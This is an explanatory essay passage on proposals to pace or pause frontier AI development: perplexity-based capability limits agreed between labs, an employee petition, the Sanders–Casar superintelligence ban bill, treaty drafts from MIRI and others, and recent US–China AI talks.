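An agreement among companies would address the problem of rivals who carry on. Also on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, which would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each limit. Pachocki suggested defining the limits by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability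 a model gives to each word that actually comes next, perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and a better predictor has a lower score.

Perplexity is attractive as a measure because a lab can calculate it from a fixed set of documents without arguing about what counts as dangerous. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's own figures four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), and offered to work with OpenAI. He also argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A lab at its limit could stop improving text prediction and use reinforcement learning instead, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. The model might become much better at hacking while its perplexity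 stayed the same.

Kaplan objects to the way the limit is measured, and the labs could find a better one. Enforcement is the harder problem. As in the two-lab example, a company that gains by breaking a promise needs to face a penalty, but companies have little power to punish one another. Companies that refuse to join, including any in China, would face no limit.

### Stops by governments

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July 2026 petition by AI company employees, asks for less than a pause. It warns that AI companies could be close to automating AI research and that society "may need the option to buy time". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing that work. Pachocki and Kaplan both signed. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that the signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic,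 Google and Meta. People who think AI should stop now and people who only want a way to slow or stop it later could both sign, so the number of signatures doesn't measure support for a pause. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that labs should start designing tools for pacing AI research without waiting for the government.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with one of a list of "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November 2026 article in Reason, objects that the ban would reach systems people already use. Any such law faces this difficulty,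 because a ban on only finished superintelligence may come too late, while a ban on the steps toward it will catch some harmless products. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

The China objection also applies more strongly to the bill than to any of the other government proposals, since an American law can't stop a lab in Beijing. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, wants a ban by treaty instead. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. That is true of governments that believe the danger is real, but a government that thinks it could keep control has a strong interest in going ahead, so a treaty has to provide for countries that don't believe in the danger.

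MIRI's researchers have drafted a detailed plan for the kind of government-imposed pause that PauseAI campaigns for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting the size of training runs and restricting dangerous research. People could still use today's safe applications. The restrictions would last until development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe. Nobody knows when that would be, and if alignment takes decades, the pause would be close to a halt.

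Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, on the view that people can't prevent it forever but can slow it down enough for the world to get ready. A fixed date is easier to explain to voters and to a suspicious rival than an open-ended condition, but 2040 might arrive before anyone has solved alignment.

Either plan would need a lot of legal work before it could become a treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, offers sample clauses based on historical precedents, but its drafters admit that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) urge international lawyers to begin work on international regulation.

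China's cooperation is the largest unknown. When American chief executives began calling for a slowdown in September, China called it a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The suspicion is understandable, because if everyone stops at once, whoever is ahead stays ahead. An American negotiator would have to offer China something for accepting second place, such as a share in the benefits of the AI that both sides allow.

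The two governments have at least started talking. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

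This is some evidence against the claim that China will never discuss limits, but not evidence that it would accept a pause, because neither government has announced a limit on training or any right to inspect the other's data centers. Each side can also say it is keeping the "under human control" promise, whatever its labs are doing. A smaller agreement that let each country's inspectors count the chips in a few of the other's large data centers could test more than another summit would. Both countries would learn whether verification works before either had to stop training anything.
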